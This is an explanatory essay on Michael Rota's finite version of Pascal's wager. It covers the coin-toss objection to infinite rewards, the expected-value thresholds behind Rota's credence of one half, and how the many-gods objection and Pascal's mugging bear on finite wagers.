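# Michael Rota's finite version of Pascal's wager

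## Pascal's wager with an infinite reward, and the coin-toss objection

Pascal's wager is an argument for living a religious life, but it doesn't try to prove that God exists. Someone who cannot tell whether God exists must still live religiously or not, and the wager treats this choice as a bet, comparing the possible gains and losses of each option. The French mathematician Blaise Pascal sketched the argument in notes for a defence of Christianity that he never finished, and the notes were published after his death as the *Pensées* ("thoughts"). The best-known form of the argument relies on an infinite reward in heaven, and much of the technical criticism is aimed at the reward being infinite.

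In 2016 Michael Rota, a philosopher at the University of St. Thomas in Minnesota, published a version of the wager that does without an infinite reward. In *A Better Version of Pascal's Wager*, an article for philosophers, Rota (2016) argues that anyone who rationally gives Christianity a credence of at least one half is rational to make a serious commitment to a Christian life and irrational not to make one. Credence is a person's degree of confidence that a claim is true, from 0 to 1. He makes the same case to general readers in his book *Taking Pascal's Wager* (2016), though there he limits the charge of irrationality to people in ordinary circumstances. Eight of the book's fifteen chapters cover the evidence for and against Christianity, since the argument doesn't apply to a reader whose credence stays below one half. Jordan (2017), reviewing the book, describes the wager as a tie-breaker: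 the evidence brings the reader to even odds, and the wager then favors commitment. If that is right, natural theology (the attempt to support belief in God by reasoning from ordinary evidence) needs to establish much less than most people suppose.

Rota designed the article's argument to avoid the moral objections to betting on God, the complaint that Pascal ignored rival religions, and several objections to infinite values. He rebuilt the argument because of the problems with infinity, which take a little decision theory to understand.

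### Credence and expected value

Rota introduces the theory with a small bet. A trusted third party tosses a fair coin and keeps the result hidden. You may pay a dollar to play, or you may pass. If you play and the coin came up heads, you get your dollar back and two more; if it came up tails, you lose the dollar. If you pass, you neither gain nor lose anything.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
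| Play | 2 | −1 |
| Pass | 0 | 0 |

In a decision table like this one, the columns are the ways the world might be, the rows are the acts open to you, and each cell gives the value of an outcome. The expected value of an act is the sum of the values in its row, each multiplied by your credence in that column. Playing has an expected value of (½ × 2) + (½ × −1) = ½, and passing has an expected value of 0. Under the standard rule, a rational person chooses the act with the highest expected value, so you should play if you care only about the money and every dollar counts the same.

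The expected value of playing depends on your credence in heads, which will be lower if you suspect that the coin favours tails. With a credence of *p* in heads, playing is worth 2*p* − (1 − *p*), or 3*p* − 1, which is above zero only if *p* is more than one third. The expected value also depends on the size of the prize. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* works through the same bet and then cuts the winnings to one dollar, so that playing with a fair coin has an expected value of 0. Since passing is also worth 0, either choice is rational, and the rule gives you no reason to prefer one.

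Rota opens the book with an eccentric billionaire who offers to leave $10 billion to whatever people or causes you name if you spend the rest of your life devoutly practising the religion you think most likely to be true. If you refuse, he will spend the money on millions of mediocre paintings of his dog. The billionaire then changes the offer to a 50 percent chance of $100 billion. The new offer has an expected value of $50 billion, five times that of the first. The prize is now uncertain, but it is still a finite amount that one can halve or double.

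### The infinite wager

Pascal's own text, in *Pensées*, is harder to pin down because it runs several arguments together. He starts from ignorance ("Reason can decide nothing here") and tells an imagined critic, who would prefer not to bet, that betting "is not optional". One of his arguments, which doesn't use probabilities, is that a person who wagers for God gains everything if he wins and loses nothing if he loses. The critic replies that he may be staking too much. In response, Pascal supposes an equal risk of gain and loss, and says that a player facing those odds would be imprudent not to stake one life to win three. He only then introduces an infinitely happy life without end, and with it the idea that the odds hardly matter. He ends by adding that the religious life is better even on earth, which would make it the right choice whether or not God exists.

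Rota finds the beginnings of four arguments here. Philosophers usually use "Pascal's wager" to mean the infinite wager. The passage about even odds and three lives is closer in form to Rota's own argument, though for Pascal it was only a step toward the infinite wager.

In its modern statement the infinite wager has three premises. The first is a decision table, in which *f*₁, *f*₂ and *f*₃ stand for any finite numbers you like:

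| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | *f*₁ |
| Wager against God | *f*₂ | *f*₃ |

The second premise is that rationality requires a credence in God's existence above zero. The third is the rule from the coin bet, that one must choose the act with the highest expected value if there is one. In this table, wagering for God means taking up a way of life and keeping to it. Pascal knew that people cannot believe at will, and he advised those who complained of this to behave as believers do, taking holy water and having masses said, until belief follows.

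The arithmetic needs two conventions about infinity. Adding a finite number to it leaves it unchanged ("Unity joined to infinity adds nothing to it", as Pascal has it), and so does multiplying it by any positive number. Let *p* be your credence that God exists. Then:

- Wagering for God: (*p* × ∞) + ((1 − *p*) × *f*₁) = ∞
- Wagering against God: (*p* × *f*₂) + ((1 − *p*) × *f*₃), which is finite

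The first line comes to infinity whether the credence is 0.9 or one in a million. In the coin bet, playing was a mistake for anyone with a credence below one third. Pascal's wager has no such threshold, so the near-atheist has the same reason to wager as the near-believer. The argument is attractive because disputes about the evidence don't matter, except with someone whose credence is 0 or infinitesimal (above 0 but smaller than every positive real number).

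### Tossing a coin for God

In a three-page 1986 paper, *Pascal's Wager and Infinite Utilities*, Antony Duff pointed out the flaw, and Alan Hájek developed the objection at length in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager* (2003). Richard Jeffrey had come close in 1983, when he remarked that an act with a .99 chance of heaven and one with a .01 chance have the same expected value if heaven has infinite value.

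Grant Pascal all three premises. Now consider a course of action that does not appear in the table: toss a fair coin, and wager for God if it lands heads and against if it lands tails. Decision theorists call this a mixed strategy, because it leaves the choice between acts to chance. Write *F* for the finite expected value of wagering against God. The expected value of the toss is

(½ × ∞) + (½ × *F*) = ∞.

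Half of infinity is still infinity, and adding a finite amount doesn't change that. Tossing the coin therefore has the same expected value as wagering outright.

The expected value is still infinite at worse odds than a coin toss. If you roll a die and wager only on a six, it is (1/6 × ∞) + (5/6 × *F*), which is infinite. It is also infinite if you wager only when your ticket wins a lottery with a million tickets. In general, if a procedure leads you to wager with probability *q*, its expected value is (*q* × ∞) + ((1 − *q*) × *F*), which is infinite for every *q* above zero.

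The same is true of people who toss no coin. Someone who ignores the question and goes out for a beer might still come to believe in God some day. If she gives that any positive credence, the formula applies with her credence as *q*, and going out for the beer has infinite expected value. So does a lifetime spent trying to avoid religion, provided the effort could fail. Duff concluded that he had no reason to try to make himself more likely to believe, since "no such increase in probability can increase the expected value of my actions" (quoted in Jackson and Rogers 2019, *Salvaging Pascal's Wager*).

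Hájek cautions that credences are personal, so someone could be certain that she will never wager for God. To show that no *rational* person is certain of this, he appeals to a principle called regularity, on which only contradictions deserve a credence of 0. A person's future conversion may be very unlikely, but it is not a contradiction. Some will find regularity too strict, but it is not essential to the objection, because the coin toss alone is enough to produce a tie.

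This tie makes the argument invalid. It resembles the one-dollar version of the coin bet, except that it includes nearly everything a person could do. Under the third premise, we should choose the act with the highest expected value when there is one, and now there isn't one. So all the premises can be true while the conclusion, that rationality requires wagering for God, is false. As Hájek and Jackson point out in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, about all the argument still rules out is wagering against God outright, with no chance of ending up wagering for him.

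A defender might object that Hájek has added rows to Pascal's table and is therefore disputing the first premise. Hájek answers that decision theorists normally list only the pure acts and take mixtures of them for granted, and that the argument is unsound on either diagnosis. This seems right. An infinite reward multiplied by any positive probability is still infinite, which let Pascal disregard how probable God is, but it also means that expected value gives no reason to prefer a higher probability of wagering to a lower one.

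### Attempts to break the tie

Most people will feel that a firm decision to wager must be better than a coin toss, whatever the arithmetic. Jackson and Rogers illustrate this with two heavens, equally happy and both eternal, where the chance of reaching one is 0.999999 and the chance of reaching the other is 0.000001. Nobody should be indifferent between them. They infer that the objection is a structural problem for the wager, not a substantive one. They are surely right about the preference, but expected value calculations with ∞ in the table cannot produce it, so the defender needs something else. Jackson and Rogers propose their own method, which compares infinite rewards by their ratio.

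In 1994, George Schlesinger proposed an extra rule that where expected values are infinite, one should choose the act that makes the prize most probable. Under this rule, wagering outright is again the best choice. Hájek grants that the rule is plausible on its face but replies that Pascal never appeals to it. Adding the rule may well produce a valid argument, but the three-premise argument remains invalid without it.

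Bradley Monton thinks that no addition is necessary. In *Mixed Strategies Can't Evade Pascal's Wager* (2011), he asks what you should do after the coin lands tails. You are an unbeliever facing the same decision as before, so if it was reasonable to toss then, it is reasonable to toss again. If you keep tossing, heads will eventually come up with probability 1, so you might as well wager now. Hájek had argued that your expected value remains infinite after tails, whatever you do next. Monton responds by comparing the toss to a raffle ticket with a 10 percent chance of winning $500, which is worth $50 before the draw and nothing once you have lost.

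The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a technical exchange that followed. Robertson replied in 2012 that the odds could worsen with each attempt. If you roll a four-sided die, then a nine-sided one, then one with sixteen sides, and so on, the chance that you ever wager is only one half. Easwaran and Monton countered the same year that an idealised agent who completes uncountably many rolls is certain to wager at some point. It is doubtful whether people, who cannot make that many rolls, should take advice from such an agent.

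Monton concedes the more damaging half of the objection. His reply works for people who can believe by choosing to. For people who can only *try* to believe, not trying also has infinite expected value, because belief may arrive anyway, and he admits that he has given them no incentive to make the effort. Pascal's own critic, who says he is "so made that I cannot believe", is one of these people. Monton also adds another difficulty. Suppose you resolve to remain an unbeliever for fifty years and then convert. As long as you have some chance of living that long, the plan has infinite expected value today, and it involves no coin toss that you could lose and so change that value.

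The remaining option is to replace ∞ with a quantity that gets smaller when halved. Hájek constructs four versions of the wager that do this. One uses the mathematician John Conway's surreal numbers, in which half of an infinite number is smaller than the whole. Another gives salvation a very large finite value. All four are valid, but Hájek is content with none of them, because each allows for something better than salvation, and Pascal thought that nothing could be better.

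That complaint has force against anyone defending Pascal's theology, but much less against Rota, who sets aside the interpretation of the text and keeps the title "Pascal's wager" only for convenience. With a finite reward, letting a coin toss decide whether you wager lowers your expected reward, so it no longer ties with wagering outright. But the calculation is then the same as in the two-dollar bet, where the size of the prize mattered and a low enough credence made playing a mistake. Whether the wager is worth making therefore depends on how much better a Christian life would be and how confident a person is that Christianity is true.

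## Rota's argument with finite values

The argument of Rota's book has three steps:

1. Committing to a Christian life is rational if the chance that Christianity is true is 50 percent or more.
2. The chance that Christianity is true is indeed 50 percent or more.
3. So committing to a Christian life is rational.

Elizabeth Jackson, in *Pragmatic Arguments for Theism*, calls this a hybrid argument because premise 1, the wager, is about what it makes sense to do, while premise 2 is about what is likely to be true. Rota supports premise 2 in the second part of the book, mainly with arguments from the existence and fine-tuning of the universe and from the resurrection.

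As Apologetics315's *Book Review* (2018) explains, Rota uses "chance" in these premises to mean the confidence that a rational person would have in Christianity given certain background information, rather than a chance like that of a coin landing heads. The argument therefore does not apply to someone who reached a credence of one half by wishful thinking.

### What committing involves

In *Why You Can Still Bet Your Life on Christ*, a short version of the argument in Christianity Today, Rota says that committing to God means seeking God through prayer, worship, reading the Bible, fellowship and thinking about religious questions, and trying to live a morally excellent life. He doesn't include belief, because you don't control your beliefs as you control your arms. If someone offers you $10,000 to believe that you have an even number of hairs on your head, you can't collect, but you can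 go to church on Sunday. Rota's recommendation is therefore possible for people who can only *try* to believe, whom Monton's reply to the coin-toss objection left out.

The billionaire in the book's first chapter asks for much the same thing. He wants you to attend services, read the scriptures, pray and follow the religion's moral teachings. Rota adds that you need not recite a creed you don't believe, and that your prayers may begin "If you're there, God". The billionaire pays only after your death, and the money can go to the starving, which should satisfy a reader who thinks it shameful to trade devotion for cash. His offer excludes anyone who is already almost certain that God does not exist.

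Rota asks whether you would accept the offer, and whether you would still accept a 50 percent chance of $100 billion. He doesn't answer for the reader, but clearly expects many to say yes both times. Those who do agree that a lifetime of religious practice can be worthwhile for an even chance at something good enough. The story doesn't show that Christianity offers such a chance, because the billionaire names the prize and tosses a fair coin, while a person considering Christianity has to estimate both the prize and the odds.

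She also has to choose. Rota counts staying undecided as a way of not committing, and Jordan explains why in his review of the book: a decision is forced when refusing to decide has the same practical effect as taking one of the options. In a publicity interview for InterVarsity Press, *"God is, or he is not"—and you must take the wager*, Rota borrows an example from the American philosopher William James. A man who indefinitely puts off proposing to a woman because he isn't perfectly sure that she will turn out to be an angel loses her as surely as if he had married someone else.

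This makes the two options exhaustive, but only because "not committing" covers very different lives, from never thinking about religion to reading theology every evening and sometimes praying. Someone who reads and prays already does some of what Rota recommends, so she would gain less by committing. The gain from committing therefore depends on the life a person would otherwise lead.

### The table

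Rota compares two possibilities, that Christianity is true and that naturalism is true. Under naturalism, there is no God or anything like God, and death is the end. He knows there are other possibilities but leaves them until he has set out the basic argument.

If Christianity is true, Rota counts six goods of committing, which Patheos' *If you take Pascal’s wager and it turns out to have been ...* (2020) lists from the book. Committing gives you the best chance you can get of eternal life. It makes you more likely to be aware of God's love during your life on earth, and more open to God's help in growing morally and spiritually. You also express gratitude to God, bring joy to God and to everyone with God in heaven, and are more likely to help other people on their way to God.

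Several of these goods go beyond self-interest, so someone who didn't care about her own salvation would still have a reason to commit. The list also makes the argument less dependent on one doctrine about the afterlife. If God eventually saves everyone, committing doesn't improve your chance of heaven, but it could still express gratitude and bring you closer to God now.

None of the six goods exists if naturalism is true. A religious life then has only its worldly costs and benefits. HuffPost's *Christianity: You Can Bet Your Life On It* reports that Rota counts lost time, a weaker sense of control and strained relationships among the costs, and better health and more stable families among the benefits. With these filled in, the table looks like this:

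| | Christianity is true | Naturalism is true |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to God | The six Christian goods, with the worldly costs and benefits of a religious life | Only the worldly costs and benefits of a religious life |
| Do not commit | A lower chance of eternal life, less of the other Christian goods and perhaps regret, with the worldly costs and benefits of a secular life | Only the worldly costs and benefits of a secular life |

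### When committing is the better bet

Let *p* be your credence in Christianity, and suppose for now that all the rest, 1 − *p*, goes to naturalism. Let *G*, the gain if true, be how much better committing is than not committing if Christianity is true. Let *L*, the loss if false, be how much worse committing is than not committing if naturalism is true. Committing has the higher expected value when

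*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *L*.

Adding *p* × *L* to both sides gives *p* × (*G* + *L*) > *L*, and so

*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

At a credence of one half, the condition is that *G* is greater than *L*, meaning that you would gain more by committing if Christianity is true than you would lose by it if naturalism is true. You can judge this without putting a number on heaven or saying how many times better one life is than another. Above one half, the condition can hold even if *G* is somewhat smaller than *L*.

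Some numbers help to show how this works, though they are only an illustration and are not Rota's. Let *G* be 100 and *L* be 10. Since only the differences between the rows matter, we can set the value of not committing at 0 in both columns:

| | Christianity is true | Naturalism is true |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to God | 100 | −10 |
| Do not commit | 0 | 0 |

At a credence of one half, committing has an expected value of (½ × 100) − (½ × 10) = 45. The break-even credence is 10/110, or about 9 percent.

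A calculation closer to the billionaire's offer gives the same result. Suppose that a religious life brings a net worldly loss of 10 whether or not Christianity is true, and that the Christian goods are worth 110. If Christianity is true, you gain 110 − 10 = 100; if it is false, you lose 10. You therefore give up 10 for certain in return for a chance *p* of receiving 110. That is worth doing when *p* × 110 is more than 10, which means when *p* is above 1/11. In the billionaire's offer, you also spend years in religious practice however his coin lands.

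Apologetics315 instead describes Rota as arguing from weak dominance, the rule that one should choose an act that does better than its rival in at least one possible case and worse in none. Committing to God would pass this test if a religious life were at least as good as a secular one even under naturalism, so that *L* was zero or negative. But then any credence above zero would be enough, and the figure of 50 percent would be unnecessary.

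Rota uses both dominance and expected-value reasoning in the Christianity Today article. He cites social science to suggest that a Christian will probably be better off even if atheism is true, which supports a dominance argument. He then considers someone who thinks Christianity is more likely true than false. If she doesn't commit, he says, she gives up a better-than-even chance at the benefits of committing for a less-than-even chance at "relatively minor advantages". This expected-value argument is the safer of the two, because it can still succeed for a person whose life religion would make somewhat worse.

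### Why Rota asks for one half

If the break-even credence can be as low as 1/11, Rota's threshold of one half seems strangely high, and more so as the stakes rise. If *L* stays at 10 and *G* rises to a million, the break-even credence falls to one in 100,001. Hájek and Jackson argue that because the wager has a finite number of possible readers, there is a lowest positive credence in God that any of them holds, and some finite reward is large enough to make wagering worthwhile even at that credence. In practice, a finite wager can therefore apply to as many readers as Pascal's infinite one. Jackson accordingly says that Rota's threshold need not be as high as 0.5, especially if the values are very large.

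Rota explains why he doesn't go lower with the example of someone raised in a cult who is almost sure its teaching is false, but who has read Pascal and stays for fear of hell. He calls this a tragic mistake, and thinks the usual version of the wager encourages it by giving too little weight to our power of reason.

Finite values alone don't protect her. Suppose her credence in the cult's teaching is one in a thousand, and she loses 10 by staying if the teaching is false. By the inequality above, she should stay if the gain would be more than 9,990, and the cult's leaders can raise it above that by describing a bad enough hell. Nick Bostrom's story of "Pascal's mugging", which Hájek and Jackson retell, has the same structure. A mugger promises Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return for his wallet, which is worth one happy day to him. Pascal gives the promise a credence of one in 10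 quadrillion. He hands over the wallet because he calculates that doing so has an expected return of 100 days.

Philosophers disagree about what has gone wrong here, or whether anything has. Some would treat very small probabilities as zero. Others reply that anyone who does this will accept a series of bets that is certain to lose them money, and it has proved hard to say which small probabilities one may ignore. Rota doesn't need to settle this, because he claims in Premise 1 only that a credence of one half is enough, which leaves open whether a lower one might be. At one half, the argument doesn't rely on an enormous *G*, so a reader who distrusts bets on tiny chances of huge prizes can still accept it.

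The restriction leaves some people without a verdict on whether to commit. On the illustrative numbers, a person with a credence of 0.3 should commit, since (0.3 × 100) − (0.7 × 10) = 23. Yet Rota says only that someone who thinks Christianity is possible but unlikely has an excellent reason to start investigating religion seriously. That caution seems right for an argument that gives no exact values, but it means his argument for commitment applies to fewer people.

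Jordan (1998), an earlier defender of a finite wager, expected to reach more nonbelievers. He thought in *Pascal's Wager Revisited* that the wager could persuade agnostics and the less confident atheists, roughly the upper third and some of the middle third of those who give God's existence a positive credence below one half. His wager was for belief in God in general. Christianity makes further claims, so a person can easily have a credence of one half in God's existence and much less in Christianity.

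### Coin tosses and late conversions

Finite values do solve the problem of mixed strategies, which sank the infinite wager because half of infinity is still infinity. Half of 45 is 22.5. At a credence of one half, the options now compare as follows:

| Way of deciding | Probability of committing | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Commit outright | 1 | 45 |
| Toss a fair coin | 1/2 | 22.5 |
| Do something with a one-in-a-hundred chance of leading to commitment | 1/100 | 0.45 |
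| Do not commit | 0 | 0 |

A procedure that leads you to commit with probability *q* has an expected value of *q* × 45, which is highest when *q* is 1. If your credence is below 1/11, committing has a negative expected value, so you do best to make *q* zero. The options tie again only when your credence is exactly 1/11, where committing, not committing and every mixture of the two are worth 0.

A more tempting alternative is to commit later. Under Pascal's arithmetic, the plan of Monton's unbeliever to convert in fifty years had infinite expected value. With finite values, the plan no longer automatically ties with committing now, but it could still be better. Suppose that he has a 90 percent chance of carrying it out, that converting late reduces the worldly loss from 10 to 1, and that it still brings all the Christian goods, worth 110. At a credence of one half, the plan is worth 0.9 ×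 (55 − 1) = 48.6, compared with 45 for committing now. If converting late brings only half of those goods, the plan is worth 0.9 × (27.5 − 1) = 23.85, and committing now is much better.

So the case against waiting depends on how much a person loses by waiting. Rota remembers challenging his father, who doesn't attend church, about the next life. His father said, "I'll worry about that when I get there!" Rota answers that it may be too late by then. His list of goods provides another answer, since a person who converts at eighty has missed decades of awareness of God's love and of chances to help others. The case against waiting would be weaker if the wager counted only entry to heaven.

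### The dispute over a finite heaven

Hájek objected that finite versions, contrary to Pascal's theology, leave room on the scale of values for something better than salvation. Hájek and Jackson report that Rota replied in 2017 that salvation might be the best thing possible for human beings as they are, even if we can conceive of greater goods. Sylvia Wenmackers has made the related point that a larger number on the scale need not correspond to any reward that could exist. These replies preserve much of what Pascal wanted, but not his claim that adding one to infinity adds nothing.

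Christians may also feel that a finite number understates the value of heaven. Jackson, in *Pascal's Wager for Christianity*, prefers infinite wagers partly because infinity seems to represent the value of an eternal heaven, or of union with God, more accurately. One could add that if knowing God is infinitely better than not knowing him, no difference in health, wealth or length of life could outweigh it. Rota's evidence about the worldly benefits of religion and his threshold of one half would then hardly matter.

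Rota can answer some of this by treating the finite value as a minimum. At a credence of one half, he needs *G* to be greater than *L*, and a heaven better than he supposed only makes *G* greater. Hájek and Jackson suggest something similar when they let the value of salvation be imprecise, anywhere from some large finite number upward. For every finite value in that range, committing outright is better than tossing a coin. The two tie only if the value is infinite and the usual arithmetic of infinity applies.

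Jordan gave a more positive case for using finite values in 1998. Under an axiom of standard decision theory, if two lotteries offer the same two prizes, you must prefer the one with the better chance of the better prize. But if that prize has infinite value, both lotteries have infinite expected value, and the rule of maximising expected value makes you indifferent between them. You therefore have to break either the axiom or the rule. A defender of the infinite wager might give up the axiom, but philosophers justify the rule by deriving it from such axioms. She also can't argue that the rule gives good results over a long run of bets, because a person makes this bet only once.

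Jordan also has practical reasons for using a finite value. An infinite total of happiness requires heaven to go on forever in time, whereas a finite value also suits Christians who think of eternity as timeless. Pascal also meant the wager for ordinary people. Jordan cites Judith Jarvis Thomson's maxim that philosophers should be suspicious of views that would shock their grocer, and he doubts that the grocer could use a wager that relies on exotic numbers.

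Several philosophers have nonetheless tried to keep heaven infinite while letting probability affect the decision. Paul Bartha replaces single utilities with ratios, which compare how far two options each lie above a common baseline. Jackson and Rogers assume that a person can enjoy only a finite amount of happiness at any moment, and compare two eternal rewards by the ratio between them as time goes on. Eddy Chen and Daniel Rubio use surreal numbers, as one of Hájek's own versions does. Only Monton keeps the ordinary infinity. The other three proposals all make wagering outright better than letting a coin toss decide, but they need mathematics that Rota can do without. They also may not recover everything Pascal wanted. Chen and Rubio find that with surreal values, not everyone with a positive credence in God ought to wager, so even with an infinite heaven a person may have to ask whether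 God is probable enough.

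## The many-gods objection and the credence of one half

Rota's basic table has one column for Christianity and one for naturalism. Anyone deciding how to live also has to consider Islam, Judaism, Hinduism and many other religions, some of which teach that Christians are badly mistaken. The many-gods objection is that Pascal ignored these religions, whose followers could offer wagers of the same form. Pasternack (2012), in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, finds this objection in both Diderot and Voltaire in the mid-eighteenth century. Diderot put it in one sentence, which Duncan quotes in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*: "an Imam could reason just as well this way".

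### Why infinite rewards tie

Duncan shows what happens to the infinite wager when we add gods with different favourites. In this table, each god gives an infinite reward to one group and nothing to anyone else:

| | God saves only Christians | God saves only Muslims | God saves only non-believers | No god |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practise Christianity | ∞ | finite | finite | finite |
| Practise Islam | finite | ∞ | finite | finite |
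| Practise no religion | finite | finite | ∞ | finite |

Without the third column, Christianity and Islam tie, and both beat having no religion, so Diderot's example of the imam doesn't help atheists. Adding the third column, for a god who saves only non-believers, does help them because it gives every row infinite expected value. Under Pascal's arithmetic, any credence above zero in such a god is enough, though few people take the possibility seriously. Gregory Mougin and Elliott Sober get the same result without a god, by supposing that unknown laws of nature give atheists eternal pleasure and theists eternal pain. If we also add infinite punishments, as Jackson and Rogers do, each row contains both ∞ and −∞, and their sum is undefined.

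A defender may try to shorten the list of gods. Feser (2025) argues that Pascal needs to consider only religions that threaten eternal damnation, but concedes that more than one does. This criterion also seems too strict, since a person who misses an infinite reward loses something infinite even if nobody punishes her.

Philosophers have invented stranger gods, including one who rewards only people who prefer Chardonnay to all other wines. Jordan would ignore any hypothesis without a living tradition behind it, because generations of inquirers have examined the traditional ones. Pasternack replies that atheists won't give that examination much weight, and that people also held the traditional belief that demons spread disease for centuries. He prefers to exclude gods on formal grounds, because a decision table needs a stable link between choices and outcomes. It therefore can't include a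 trickster like the Norse god Loki, who might reward one devotee and reject another on a whim. But that rule doesn't exclude Islam, which was Diderot's example.

### Rota's reply

Rota answers the objection in the fourth chapter of his book by comparing the evidence for different religions. In Christianity Today he grants that Muslims and Jews could make a similar wager, and says such a wager gives you a reason to practise some religion rather than none. Which one you should practise depends on what is likely to be true. If you think Christianity is probably true, you must think anything contradicting it is probably false.

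The billionaire's offer in the book has the same structure, since it requires you to practise whichever religion you think most likely to be true. Pascal's approach seems to differ from Rota's, which puts the Christian God in the decision table from the start. Jordan (2017) reads Pascal as first wagering for God in general and then arguing for Christianity from miracles and fulfilled prophecies.

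The objection is hardest to answer for religions that would punish Christians. Pate (2016), in *Book Write-Up*, imagines someone who chooses Christianity and then finds that she had to be a Muslim to avoid hell. According to HuffPost, Rota's advice is again to sift through the religions and commit to the one that seems most likely to be true. The reviewer adds that we need not fear a neighbouring god who doesn't exist. That is true, but the person in Pate's example doesn't know whether this god exists. If she gives him a credence of 0.2, she faces a one-in-five chance of hell by her own estimate.

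Apologetics315 reports a stronger claim, that committing to the Christian God still weakly dominates practising no religion. That claim fails if she gives any credence to a god who treats Christians worse than the uncommitted. Jackson and Rogers cite Homer Simpson's worry that he has chosen the wrong god and that "every time we go to church, we're making him madder and madder". Rota's reply works better as an argument about expected value, where a credence of one half has a definite use.

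### What one half guarantees

Suppose a reader has a credence *p* in Christianity and compares committing to God with one particular alternative, such as practising no religion. As before, *G* is how much better committing is if Christianity is true. She spreads the remaining credence, 1 − *p*, over naturalism and any number of rival religions. Let *M* be the largest amount by which committing is worse than the alternative under any of these other hypotheses. Then the expected value of committing exceeds that of the alternative by at least

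(*p* × *G*) − ((1 − *p*) × *M*).

If *M* is no greater than *G*, this is at least (*p* × *G*) − ((1 − *p*) × *G*), or (2*p* − 1) × *G*. That amount is zero or positive when *p* is at least one half, so committing is then at least as good as the alternative, provided no rival hypothesis makes it worse by more than *G*. Committing is strictly better if *p* is above one half, or if she gives some credence to a hypothesis on which she would lose less than *G* by committing.

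The number of religions doesn't appear in Rota's argument. If someone rationally gives Christianity a credence of one half, the remaining half is divided among naturalism and all the other gods, however many there are. So the common objection that a believer has almost no chance of picking the right god out of thousands can't be true of that person.

Not every other religion counts against committing to Christianity. If God saves everyone, Christians and atheists receive the same reward, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The possibility of a god who regards Christians as closer to the truth than atheists gives someone deciding whether to commit a further reason to do so rather than have no religion. She needs to worry about hypotheses under which Christians do worse than people who choose the alternative, and about how much worse they do.

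The value of *G* depends on the alternative. Someone choosing between Christianity and Islam has to ask how much better a Christian life would be than a Muslim one if Christianity is true, and make the reverse comparison if Islam is true.

### A table with three hypotheses

We can add a rival religion to the illustrative numbers from Rota's basic argument. Let the credences be 0.5 for Christianity, 0.3 for naturalism and 0.2 for the rival religion. Practising the true religion brings a net gain of 100, practising a false one brings a net loss of 10, and practising neither is worth 0.

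| | Christianity (0.5) | Naturalism (0.3) | Rival (0.2) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to God | 100 | −10 | −10 | 45 |
| Practise the rival | −10 | −10 | 100 | 12 |
| Practise neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Christianity wins easily, so there is no longer a tie. The rival is still better than no religion on these numbers, so Rota is right that a wager can favour some religion over none before we know which one to choose.

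If the rival's reward is *x* instead of 100, practising it has an expected value of (0.2 × *x*) − 8, which is more than 45 when *x* is above 265. At a reward of 300, the expected value is 52. The reader still thinks Christianity is two and a half times as likely to be true, but under the expected-value rule she should practise the other religion.

A threat works in the same way as a promise. If the rival's reward stays at 100 but its god imposes an extra loss of *y* on Christians alone, committing to God is worth 45 − 0.2*y*. That is worse than practising the rival when *y* is above 165, and worse than practising neither when *y* is above 225. If the rival god punishes Christians and the uncommitted equally, committing to God stays 45 ahead of practising neither, but practising the rival still becomes the best option when *y* is above 165.

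These results agree with the guarantee, which covers a rival reward of up to 100. Between 100 and 265, Christianity still wins because naturalism has some of the remaining credence, and the two religions do equally well if naturalism is true. Above 265, the rival's stakes are high enough that Christianity loses.

### When a rival offers more

A large enough reward can compensate for any shortage of credence. If we keep Christianity at 0.5 and move credence between naturalism and the rival, the rival needs the following rewards to overtake it:

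| Credence in the rival | Reward needed |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | more than 265 |
| 0.01 | more than 5,490 |
| One in a million | more than 54,999,990 |

This brings back the problem of the cult. By asking for a credence of one half, Rota avoided recommending a religion that its own member thinks is almost certainly false. But if the decision table includes the cult as a rival with a tiny credence and an enormous promised reward, the expected-value rule can still favor it, despite his threshold.

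One response is to limit how good any reward can be. Jackson and Rogers give this problem as a reason for capping the happiness a person can enjoy at any one moment. Without a limit, they say, someone could propose a "super-worldview" that promised so much pleasure that it won at any credence. Rota's suggestion that salvation may be the best thing possible for human beings would help in the same way. If Christian salvation is the best we can receive, no rival can offer 265 against its 100.

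Even if rewards are limited, punishments can still affect the wager. Suppose the best possible reward is 100 and the worst punishment is a loss of 100, and compare a mild form of Christianity, in which God annihilates the unsaved, with a rival religion that sends Christians to hell. At a credence of 0.2 in the rival, committing to God is worth 45 − 20 = 25 and committing to the rival is worth 12. At a credence of 0.3, with naturalism down to 0.2, the values are 45 − 30 = 15 and 23. So even with both limits in place, committing to a harsher religion can be worth more than committing to a more probable one. A Christian who believes in hell can offset this by adding a similar loss for followers of the rival, but then the wager depends on a doctrine that Rota's list of goods let him avoid.

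Another response is to give less credence to more extravagant promises. Suppose the reader halves her credence in a rival each time it doubles its reward. If the reward starts at 100 and her credence at 0.2, their product stays at 20, so the rival never reaches 45. If she reduces her credence by only a third each time, the rival is ahead after four doublings, when it offers 1,600 and her credence is about 0.04.

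Lowering credence in exact proportion to the promised reward is reasonable when the promise comes from a mugger or a cult leader, who can inflate it at will. It is less clear why the same rule should hold for an ancient religion. The rule also has to apply to Christianity, which makes an extravagant promise, so Rota's reader must still have a credence of one half after applying it.

Duncan thinks that a bidding war between religions takes the numbers too literally. He represents salvation by an "arbitrarily large" finite number, *H*, which stands for the idea that salvation is incomparably better than worldly goods and doesn't measure how much better. For a choice between Christianity and no religion, he derives the condition

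*p*(god who saves only Christians) − *p*(god who saves only non-believers) > *f* / *H*,

where *f* collects all the finite worldly values. Since *H* is as large as we like, the right-hand side is practically zero, and the more probable of the two gods wins. This ends the bidding, but only because Duncan gives every god the same *H*. A reader who has reasons to think one heaven better than another would have to ignore them.

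### The most probable religion

If the rewards are equal, a Christian wager doesn't need a credence as high as one half. Jackson argues that you should wager on whichever religion is most probable among those that offer infinite goods, even if its probability is low. This rule relies on the infinity-preserving methods mentioned earlier, under which a more probable infinite good is worth more than a less probable one.

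Suppose someone has credences of 0.9 in naturalism, 0.06 in Christianity and 0.04 in Islam. Rota's only advice to her is to investigate. On Jackson's rule, she should commit to Christianity, provided she thinks it even less likely that atheists go to heaven and theists to hell. Jackson suspects that many Western atheists and agnostics similarly think every religion improbable but would pick Christianity if one had to be true. For them, the evidence would need to show only that Christianity is more likely than other religions.

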